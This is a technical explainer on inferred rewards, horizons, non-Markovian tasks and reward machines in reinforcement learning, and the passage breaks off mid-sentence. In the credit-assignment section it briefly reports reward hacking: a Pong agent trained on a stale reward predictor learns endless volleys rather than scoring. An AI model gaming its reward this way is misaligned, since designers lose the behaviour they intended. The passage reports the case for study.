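# Inferred short-horizon rewards and long-term tasks in reinforcement learning

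## What are inferred rewards, horizons and delayed credit?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks people want done, such as cleaning a table or giving a helpful answer, have no score, and nobody knows how to write one down. Engineers therefore often estimate a reward from human judgments, such as which of two video clips looks better, how good the last move was, or what an expert would have done. This estimate is called an *inferred reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the reward function that would express what the person wants, which usually nobody can observe.

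The judgments used to infer rewards tend to cover much less time than the tasks the agent has to complete. Someone who compares two 1.5-second clips sees very little of an hour-long task, and nothing that happened before the clips began. An agent can maximize a reward inferred from such clips and still fail at the task. Whether it fails depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

### States, returns and values

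For a robot that serves coffee in an office, the *state* $s_t$ at time step $t$ describes where it stands, whether it holds a cup, and whether someone is asking for coffee at that moment. Its *action* $a_t$ is what it does next, such as driving left or starting the machine. The robot chooses actions using a *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the reward function returns a number, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. A reward that depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, is a *Markov reward*. Calling a reward Markov assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that matters, which will not hold for the coffee robot.

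The agent's aim is to maximise its *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of its weight; at $\gamma = 0.99$ it keeps about 61%. So a change in the second decimal place, which looks like a technicality in a configuration file, makes the distant reward more than a hundred times heavier.

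Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it gives the agent a reason to collect rewards sooner. Murphy also interprets a discounting agent as behaving as though the interaction had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, so that it expects to last roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For a robot that acts ten times a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ means looking about two seconds ahead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a stricter measure, defining the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps $H$ after which all remaining rewards together carry at most a share $\eta$ of the total weight. With a constant discount factor, the remaining share is $\gamma^H$, so ignoring the last 1% gives a horizon of 44 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

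The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onward if it follows a given policy. The Q-value is the same expectation with the first action fixed, and the *advantage* is the difference between the two:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average in that state. Under an optimal policy, no action can beat that average, so the best action has an advantage of zero and the others have negative advantages. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes this optimal advantage as a measure of how much expected return an action gives up.

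A toy example from Murphy shows how the discount factor $\gamma$ changes the values of actions even when the reward function stays the same. An agent starts in the middle of a vertical corridor of five cells. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, entering the top cell gives 0, and either one ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping down has a value of 0.9, while stepping up has a value of 0.729 because the agent must then turn round and come back. The advantages are 0 and −0.171, so the agent can tell that stepping down is better. With $\gamma = 1$, both actions have a value of 1 because the agent can eventually reach the goal either way, so the values don't favor the shorter route. With $\gamma = 0$, both have a value of 0 because the reward is more than one step away.

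### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way of inferring a reward goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the score. Three processes ran in parallel. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to maximise a predicted reward. Software cut pairs of short clips, called *segments*, from the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person, who picked the better one, declared a tie or clicked "can't tell". A neural network, the reward predictor, learned from the comparisons collected so far and gave the agent updated reward predictions.

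The segments in the Atari games were 25 timesteps long, or 1.7 seconds of play. Those in the robot tasks lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 timesteps depending on the task. Raters took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair.

A choice between two clips is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores; the Elo ratings of chess players rest on much the same idea. The model treats the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ as a function of the predicted reward summed over each:

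$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Suppose the predictor gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 1. Only the difference counts, and a difference of 2 yields a probability of 0.88 that the person picks the first. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made. If the person picks the first clip, the penalty is 0.13. If the person picks the second, it is 2.13, and the update pushes down the predicted rewards in the first clip and pushes up those in the second. Over hundreds or thousands of comparisons the network settles on per-step scores that reproduce most of the choices. (Summed reward is one assumption about how people judge clips, and other preference models exist.)

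Comparisons still leave the inferred rewards partly undetermined. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A clip's total also does not show which of its steps earned it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons constrain the ordering of clips but do not determine a unique per-step reward. The predictor has to spread each verdict over the steps of the clip, so it faces a small credit problem of its own before the agent starts learning from the rewards.

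The method worked well, which is why people still use it. With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues trained agents that nearly matched those trained on the real reward across their robot tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no existing reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. But in most of these tasks, a person can recognise good behaviour from a second and a half alone, such as when the robot moves right or the ship shoots an enemy. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback failed to clear even the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge.

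Their instructions to raters made the limit explicit. The robot instructions read, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," and the Atari version told raters not to worry about how the agent had reached its situation. This is sensible if the goal is consistent labels, but it also removes history from the data by design.

Clips are kept short mostly to save human time, and their length seems to depend more on the labelling budget than on the task. Christiano and colleagues found that the predictor learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, and they chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that segments take less effort to rate than full trajectories. Short segments remain common. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for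 learning from several kinds of feedback at once, uses simulated segments of 10 steps in grid worlds and 32 steps elsewhere. But according to *SP3O* (2026), nobody has justified using segments instead of full-length trajectories or examined the choice theoretically.

Comparisons are only one source of inferred rewards. In TAMER, an early system that Lambert lists among the precursors of current methods, people repeatedly scored an agent's actions and a model learned to predict the scores. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain expert demonstrations. *MAVRL* combines comparisons, demonstrations and ratings with information about when a person would stop the agent. Feedback can also come from an AI, and Murphy describes two versions of this. In one, a language model predicts which answer a person would prefer, and a reward model learns from those predictions as it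 would from human preferences. In the other, the language model assigns the reward directly.

Chatbot training uses largely the same formula in a different setting. The rater, human or AI, now compares two complete answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. Lambert explains that developers usually treat the whole answer as one action, apply no discounting, and end the episode there. Developers now also train chatbots on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a maths answer or code that must pass its tests. The check supplies the reward, so nobody has to infer it from preferences.

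### Three spans that need not match

"Short-horizon reward" can mean at least three things. The *feedback window* is the stretch of behaviour that the evaluator sees before judging. The *reward memory* is how much history the reward function takes as input. The *planning horizon* is how far into the future the learner counts rewards, and the discount factor often sets it. Designers set the first in the labelling interface, the second in the reward model's inputs and the third in the learning algorithm's settings, so the three can differ.

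| Setting | Feedback window | Reward memory | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Christiano and colleagues | 25 timesteps (1.7 seconds) | 4 frames | $\gamma = 0.99$, roughly 100 steps |
| Simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues | 15 to 60 timesteps (1.5 seconds) | current observation and action | $\gamma = 0.995$, roughly 200 steps |
| Chatbot answering one prompt, Lambert | two complete answers | the prompt and the whole answer | end of the answer, no discounting |

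In the Atari row, the agent plans over a much longer stretch than any rater saw. At 15 timesteps a second, the four frames behind each score cover about a quarter of a second, while rewards keep at least 1% of their weight for about half a minute. The agent adds up hundreds of these scores, which is fine if the quality of half a minute of play is the sum of the quality of its moments.

The feedback window can be long while the reward memory is short. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained reward models on labels for whole episodes, which ran for up to 100 steps in their navigation tasks. A programmed oracle supplied the labels, as often happens in this research. In one task, a treasure gave a reward only if the agent had first collected a key, but the state contained only the agent's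 position. Their baseline model scored each step independently and summed the scores. Its feedback window was the entire episode, but its reward memory was one step, so it could not represent the key. Another of their models carried a hidden state from step to step, which extended the memory to the full episode without changing the labels. Murphy cites an intermediate design, a Minecraft reward model that takes the most recent frames as input because a single frame rarely shows whether the player has just sheared a sheep.

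The opposite mismatch is easy to construct. Christiano and colleagues mention that a recurrent network, which carries information forward through a sequence, could let the reward depend on everything the agent has observed. But if that network is trained on 1.5-second clips, it has no examples from which to learn long-term dependencies, since no clip contains both an event and a consequence that comes ten minutes later. The agent may still plan over any horizon.

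A chatbot in the middle of a conversation can have a short planning horizon even when the other two horizons are long. The evaluator reads the whole exchange, and so does the reward model, because the earlier turns are part of the prompt. But if training treats the next reply as a complete episode, nothing after that reply counts. A question that would be useful three turns later then earns credit only if the evaluator already sees its merit.

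### The coffee robot

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has requested it and nobody has served it yet. The robot's state includes current requests and deliveries but not past ones. This makes the task *non-Markovian*, meaning that success depends on an earlier event that the current state does not contain.

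The robot may arrive at a desk with a full cup when the person there asked for coffee five minutes ago, or when nobody asked. The state is the same in both cases, so a Markov reward must be the same too, which makes it wrong for at least one of them. Gaon and Brafman observe that an agent unaware of this problem may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort a cup takes. Suppose a wanted cup is worth 1, an unwanted cup is worth 0, and making either one carries a penalty of 0.3. If an order is outstanding half the time, a cup brings 0.2 on average, so the robot does best by always making coffee. If that drops to a fifth of the time, a cup loses 0.1 on average and the robot does best by making none.

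Inferring the reward from clips does not help. A rater who sees 1.5 seconds of a delivery cannot tell whether the cup was wanted. If the clip is long enough to include the request, the rater can tell, but a reward function without memory still cannot represent the difference.

Now suppose an engineer adds a variable that marks an outstanding order, and both the reward function and the policy can read it. The reward pays 1 when an ordered cup arrives and 0 at every other step. This reward is correct, but learning from it may still be slow, because the robot has to take the order, drive to the kitchen, work the machine and carry the cup back before it receives any reward. If that takes 50 steps, the robot has to work out which of them contributed to the reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, a standard method that Murphy describes,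 the agent corrects its estimate of each state's value using its estimate for the next state. The first successful delivery therefore raises the estimated value only of the state just before it, the second also raises the value of the state before that, and it takes about 50 successful trips to raise the value of the state where the order was placed. A discount factor of 0.9 adds a separate difficulty, because at the time of the order the cup is worth only half a percent of its full reward, and almost any penalty for driving outweighs that.

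More practice or a better method of credit assignment helps the robot with the correct reward, but only makes the robot whose reward does not depend on the order more reliably wrong. Christiano and colleagues also saw an agent learn from a wrong reward on Pong, although the cause was stale data rather than short clips. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endlessly repeating volleys. *Reward hacking* is the general term for getting a high measured reward through behaviour the designer would reject.

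The two failures can produce the same behaviour, such as a robot not bringing coffee when it should. One way to tell them apart is to compare the inferred return of a recorded good run, in which coffee is ordered and served, with that of the robot's actual behaviour. If the good run scores lower even without discounting, that points to a wrong reward. If it scores lower only with discounting, the planning horizon is too short. If it scores higher with and without discounting, the reward already favours the right behaviour, but the robot has not learned it yet.

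## Which tasks can a reward that sees only the present not express?

No Markov reward works for the coffee robot, because the right score depends on an order that the state does not record. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked more generally whether, for a given environment and task, any Markov reward function would lead a return-maximising agent to do the task. If none would, better feedback cannot help, because the reward learner is searching a set of functions that does not contain the right one.

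### What counts as a task

We need to describe a task without mentioning reward before we can ask whether a reward expresses it. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. They consider three kinds of task description.

Alice might name a *set of acceptable policies*. A reward expresses this task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible value from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. A weaker standard lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. She might instead give an *ordering of policies* from best to worst, and the policies' values must follow that order. Or she might give an *ordering of trajectories*, which ranks sequences of N states and actions, and the returns must follow that ranking. Trajectory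 orderings are the closest of the three to what raters supply when they compare clips.

A Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the current state. The reward is 1 when the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm this result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, but they point out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

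In their main theorem, Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One counterexample of each kind is enough to prove this, and the same small example works for all three.

### Each action in exactly one state

An agent can be in state $s_0$ or $s_1$, and in each it can take action $a_1$ or $a_2$. In the simplest version, either action moves it to the other state. The task is to take a different action in each state. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the policy that takes $a_i$ in $s_0$ and $a_j$ in $s_1$, the acceptable policies are $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, and the unacceptable ones are $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$.

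Suppose some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, optimal. The agent keeps visiting both states, so an optimal policy must take an optimal action in each; otherwise changing the action there would raise its return. Because $\pi_{12}$ is optimal, $a_1$ is optimal in $s_0$ and $a_2$ is optimal in $s_1$. Because $\pi_{21}$ is optimal, $a_2$ is optimal in $s_0$ and $a_1$ is optimal in $s_1$. Both actions are therefore optimal in both states, so any combination of them is an optimal policy, including the unacceptable policies $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$.

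The weaker standard does not rescue the task. Starting from $s_0$, the value of each policy is

$$V(\pi_{ij}) = \frac{R(s_0,a_i) + \gamma R(s_1,a_j)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

and it follows that

$$V(\pi_{12}) + V(\pi_{21}) = V(\pi_{11}) + V(\pi_{22}).$$

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. If Alice gives a reward of 1 for $a_1$ in $s_0$ and 1 for $a_2$ in $s_1$, for example, $\pi_{12}$ becomes the best of the four policies but $\pi_{21}$ becomes the worst. The right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, whereas a Markov reward scores each action separately and adds up the scores. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transitions does not solve this problem.

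They also give a more natural example, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. The state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up, always down), and Alice can easily reward any one of them. But to make all four optimal, she has to make every direction optimal in every cell, which makes moving at random optimal too.

### Testing whether a reward exists

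For a small environment, a computer can check whether a suitable reward exists. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of the policy from the start state is then

$$V_\pi = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a).$$

The environment and the policy determine $\rho_\pi$, so only the rewards are unknown. Requiring one policy to beat another by at least $\epsilon$ gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies equal value and put them ahead of the rest by the largest possible $\epsilon$. If that $\epsilon$ is positive, the program returns a reward that expresses the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does.

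The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with unacceptable ones that differ from them in exactly one state. Comparing every pair of policies would be impractical, since 20 states with four actions each already allow about a trillion deterministic policies. The smaller set of comparisons is enough because one can improve any unacceptable policy one state at a time until it is optimal, and along the way it must become one of the unacceptable policies the algorithm checks. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but needs an exact model of the environment. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

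They used the test to see how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a Markov reward could express. Most environments had four states and three actions, and they varied six properties, including the number of states, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike and was higher under the weaker standard.

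This is decent evidence that the two-state example is not an isolated case. It is much weaker evidence of how often a reward that sees only the present fails to express a real task, because nobody wants an agent to carry out a random set of policies, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

### A reward that reads the last K steps

Both examples need very little memory. If the reward could also depend on the previous action, Alice could reward switching actions in the two-state task and repeating them on the grid. So perhaps a reward that depends on the last $K$ steps, for some reasonable $K$, would be enough in practice.

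Such a reward has a limit of the same kind. If two histories end in the same $K$ steps, they get the same score at that moment, even if only one of them fulfils the task. Their total scores may still differ, because they may have earned different scores earlier, and the agent maximises the total. But this does not help in the case of the coffee robot.

Suppose that at least $K$ steps pass between the moment when someone may order and the moment when the robot starts making coffee, and that nothing in between records the order. No window of $K$ steps then contains both events. Every score depends on the order or on the cup, or on neither, but never on both, so the return splits into two parts:

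$$G = A(\text{order or no order}) + B(\text{cup or no cup})$$

Bringing a cup therefore changes the return by $B(\text{cup}) - B(\text{no cup})$, whether or not anyone ordered. With the cup values from the earlier example, that change should be +0.7 after an order and −0.3 without one, but it cannot equal both. Discounting scales the two cases equally, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. The robot can earn reward for hearing an order and for delivering a cup, but not specifically for delivering a cup that someone ordered. This is the same argument as the two-state proof, with a delay between the two choices.

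For a robot that acts ten times a second, an order placed five minutes ago is 3,000 steps back. A longer window helps only with delays that fit inside it. If the office cancelled every order after a minute, a window of a little over 600 steps would be enough. But the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length $K$, and Abel and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are reasonable to learn.

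The argument fails when the current observation reveals the past. If the person who orders puts a slip on the desk, or a lamp stays lit until the coffee arrives, the two histories no longer look the same at the end, and $K = 1$ is enough. The robot could also keep the evidence itself by carrying the slip on its tray. Construction tasks often need no added marker, since a finished wall is good evidence that somebody built it, but permission given an hour ago usually leaves no such evidence.

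*MineCLIP*, a reward model for the video game Minecraft, is an early example of a windowed reward. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained it on 640,000 short YouTube clips with matching transcripts to score how well a video clip fits a written goal. During reinforcement learning, it scored the agent's latest 16 frames. The agent also received a reward for final success on tasks that the simulator could check, but on open-ended tasks MineCLIP was the only source of reward.

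Fan and colleagues got good results on many of the twelve tasks they tried. Agents milked a cow in 64.5% of test episodes, compared with 62.8% with a hand-written reward and none with the success reward alone. They laid carpet in 97.6% of episodes but sheared sheep in only 12.1%, compared with 52.3% for shearing with the hand-written reward. A few moments of video are usually enough to recognise milking, digging or carpet-laying, so these tasks hardly test the limit of a 16-frame window. The same benchmark also includes tasks such as surviving for a given number of days, and 16 frames do not show how many days have passed.

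*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) later changed the MineCLIP reward so that the agent received it only when the score reached a new maximum for the episode. The agent also received a reward of 1 for obtaining the target item. With this change, the agent cannot keep collecting MineCLIP reward by holding one promising view. The reward also now depends on history, though only through the best score so far, so the same 16 frames may be rewarded the first time but not the second.

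### Goals with different time preferences

History can matter even when every part of a task has a perfectly good Markov reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the discount factor for play is 0.5, because play is mostly about today. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its work value and its play value:

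| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the choice looks the same, so the best plan is again to play for one day. Someone who replans each morning ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, they must remember that they have already played for a day. No Markov reward with one fixed discount factor can make this plan the only optimal one, because the problem has only one state, so some policy that does the same thing every day is always optimal.

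Pitis proves a general version. He assumes that the individual goals and their combination all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for representing preferences by expected utility. He also assumes that preferences about a future choice stay the same when the time comes to make it, and that two options are equally good under the combination whenever they are equally good under every individual goal. No Markov combination meets all these conditions if the goals may have different discount factors, but a weighted sum does if they share one. The theorem would apply to a household robot that serves two people, one more patient than the other.

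The repair adds one number per goal, a weight that can change over time. If the combined discount factor is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 while the weight on play is multiplied by 5/9 each day. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day, play is worth only 0.28, so the agent works from then on. It only has to remember how many days have passed.

Pitis himself objects to the assumption that preferences agree over time. Taken strictly, it lets the preferences of the first day decide everything that follows, which is unattractive when people change their minds or a new generation takes over. He suggests letting the old weights fade gradually, but the agent would still need some memory.

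Skalse and Abate find similar limits for other ways of combining or adjusting goals. If a task ranks all policies using several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only when it is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out tasks such as "maximise the worst-off goal" or "maximise speed once safety reaches a threshold". A Markov reward may also fail to express risk aversion, because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned.

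Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several Markov rewards together can express tasks that a single one cannot. In the two-state task with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose $a_2$ gets 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, $a_1$ gets 0 on both, and a policy passes if it totals at least 2 on the first and at least −8 on the second. The totals on the first reward are 0 for $\pi_{11}$, 4.7 for $\pi_{12}$, 5.3 for $\pi_{21}$ and 10 for $\pi_{22}$, and those on the second are their negatives. The first threshold rules out $\pi_{11}$ and the second rules out $\pi_{22}$, so only the two acceptable policies pass. Miura proves that this approach works for any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one does.

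The coffee robot's task fails that condition. Suppose people order half the time. One robot brings coffee exactly when someone ordered it, and another brings coffee exactly when nobody did. On average, both receive the same number of orders and deliver the same number of cups, so their expected totals are identical under every Markov reward. Adding more Markov rewards does not distinguish the robots, because none of them can depend on whether a cup was ordered.

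### When a Markov reward is enough

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that one can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the exact conditions under which this is true. They start from preferences over histories, or over lotteries between histories, rather than over policies. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function $u$ represents them, and one can always define a reward as the change in utility that each new step brings. That reward may depend on the entire history. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. The five axioms hold if and only if there is a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, which may vary from step to step, such that

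$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is one step of experience and $h$ is the history that follows it. So a step may add a fixed amount, and it may make everything after it count for less. It may not reverse the preference between two continuations, because $\gamma(t)$ is never negative. An order for coffee does exactly that: a cup is worse than no cup before the order and better than no cup after it.

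Bowling and colleagues use this result to criticise the examples of Abel and colleagues (Abel and Dabney worked on both papers). In one example, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, but they produce the same outcomes, and Bowling and colleagues see no reason to prefer one to the other. That seems right, and the case against Markov rewards is better without this example. Bowling and colleagues also object more broadly that if a goal is just a list of acceptable policies, an agent with that goal only needs to carry out the list, which takes little intelligence.

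Their criticism of the two-state task is weaker. They show that the task violates temporal γ-indifference, and they point out that adding information to the state resolves the violation. But a preference can violate this axiom without being irrational. The coffee order also violates it, and wanting coffee only when one has asked for it is perfectly reasonable. The axiom is better understood as a condition on the match between the task and the state, and on that reading the two papers agree.

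Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state includes. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives an example in which an agent arriving at a market earns 1 if it collected gold on the way and 1.1 if it collected platinum. This reward is non-Markovian if the state is only the agent's position, but Markovian if the state also includes what the agent has collected. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) likewise treats a history-dependent reward as Markovian once the state includes a record of progress. If the state were the whole history, every reward would be Markovian, but the agent would never see the same state twice.

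Recent work has mostly compared ways of stating goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list eleven and rate eight as more expressive than Markov reward. One of these is lexicographic reward, in which a lower-priority goal only breaks ties in a higher one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers an axiomatic framework for it. Extra expressiveness often has drawbacks. According to Abel and Ho, lexicographic rewards do not support dynamic programming, the efficient step-by-step computation of values that much of reinforcement learning relies on. A more expressive form also isn't always able to express what a task needs. Abel and Ho mark only two of the eleven, temporal logic and rewards written as programs, as able to express time, and the coffee robot needs one of those or a better state.

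When a reward is inferred, engineers usually define the state before they collect any feedback, by choosing the reward model's inputs. Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markov reward and so assume that one exists. If a task depends on the order of events but the inputs leave that order out, the model can only learn a score somewhere between those for the right and wrong orders, and more labels of the same kind will only reduce the uncertainty in that score.

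## How can a reward be given memory, and can that memory be learned?

The usual fix is to enlarge the state and keep the reward Markov. An engineer writes down what the robot must track as an *automaton*, which has a finite set of internal states and moves between them when certain events happen. A *reward machine* is an automaton that also gives a reward on its moves.

### A machine for the coffee robot

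The coffee robot needs a machine with two internal states, one for when an order is outstanding and one for when none is.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | someone orders | Order outstanding | 0 |
| No order | robot delivers a cup | No order | 0 |
| Order outstanding | someone orders | Order outstanding | 0 |
| Order outstanding | robot delivers a cup | No order | 1 |

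If neither event happens, the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. The penalty of 0.3 for making a cup depends only on the robot's action, so it can remain an ordinary Markov reward alongside the machine.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define a reward machine by its states, its events, a function $\delta_u$ that gives the next machine state and a function $\delta_r$ that gives the reward. The machine also depends on a *labelling function* $L$, which detects events such as orders and deliveries in what happens around the robot. The engineer then joins the machine's state $u$ to the environment's state $s$. With $\ell = L(s,a,s')$ for the event at this step, the joined state changes according to

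$$P'(s',u' \mid s,u,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\;\mathbf{1}[u' = \delta_u(u,\ell)], \qquad r' = \delta_r(u,\ell).$$

The environment changes state as before, and the machine's table determines its next state. The reward now depends only on the current combined state of the two and the step just taken, so it is Markov, and standard algorithms work without changes.

Suppose the robot is either at the desk or in the kitchen, with or without a cup. That makes four environment states and eight joined states. If driving, making coffee and handing it over take one step each, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and nobody orders again, the values and best actions are:

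| Robot | No order | Order outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| At the desk, no cup | 0 (wait) | 0.459 (drive to the kitchen) |
| In the kitchen, no cup | 0 (wait) | 0.51 (make coffee) |
| In the kitchen, with a cup | 0 (wait) | 0.9 (drive to the desk) |
| At the desk, with a cup | 0 (wait) | 1 (hand it over) |

Without the machine, the two columns would merge into one, and the robot would have to do the same thing in each row whether or not anyone had ordered.

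The machine doubles the number of states, which is a small increase compared with what a reward that reads the last $K$ steps would require. The window of $K$ steps has to grow with the delay, but the machine needs only two states whether the order came five minutes or five hours ago. The number of machine states does grow with the number of things to track. Ten desks with separate orders need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ machine states, and combining these with an office that has 1,000 environment states gives about a million states, which is a serious problem for a method that stores a value for each one. A neural network can take the ten order flags as ten extra inputs, although it still has to learn how to use them.

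The two-state machine also cannot record a second order from the same desk while the first is outstanding. Counting up to $n$ orders takes $n+1$ states, so no finite machine can count without an upper limit. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), which uses language models to write reward machines, names counting as something its machines cannot capture. This hardly matters for an office, where a limit of twenty cups would be enough.

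### The policy has to read the memory too

An engineer might give the machine's state to the reward function but forget to give it to the policy. Every reward the robot receives is then correct, but when the robot is by the desk with empty hands, the policy gets the same input whether or not someone has ordered, so it has to choose the same action. At best it averages 0.2 if people order half the time and 0 if they order a fifth of the time, the same as under the reward without memory. A policy that reads the machine's state makes coffee only when someone has ordered it, and averages 0.35 and 0.14 in the same two cases. Longer training does not help, because given only the policy's input, the same delivery sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, as if the reward were random.

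In five tasks with history-dependent rewards, Early and colleagues gave some agents both the true reward and the hidden information it depended on, and gave others only the true reward. The agents without the hidden information performed poorly.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, in which one policy was trained on up to ten grid-world tasks at once. With the machines' rewards but not their states, the policy struggled because it could not tell which subgoal was active. With the states but not the rewards, its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. With both, its performance stayed high. This is weaker evidence about memory than the result from Early and colleagues, because the machine's state also identifies which task the policy is doing.

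A policy without memory can still succeed if it never has to act differently in the same state, for example if one fixed route passes the key and then the treasure without crossing itself. Gaon and Brafman saw ordinary algorithms learn such routes in a small grid world, though preliminary tests suggested that this becomes much less likely as the world grows. A policy can also have its own memory, such as a recurrent network that reads the whole history, but it then has to learn what to remember. Parac, Nodari and colleagues found that agents with a learned reward machine outperformed recurrent ones, even when the event detector made mistakes.

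If an agent observes only part of its surroundings, the memory needed to compute the reward may not be enough for it to act well. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the smallest reward machine is not necessarily the best one under partial observability.

### Writing the task in temporal logic

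Drawing an automaton by hand is error-prone for longer tasks. *Temporal logic* offers a more compact notation, which adds operators such as "eventually" ($\Diamond$), "always" ($\Box$) and "until" ($\mathsf{U}$) to ordinary logic. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, write a task with subgoals $g_1$ to $g_n$ in a fixed order as

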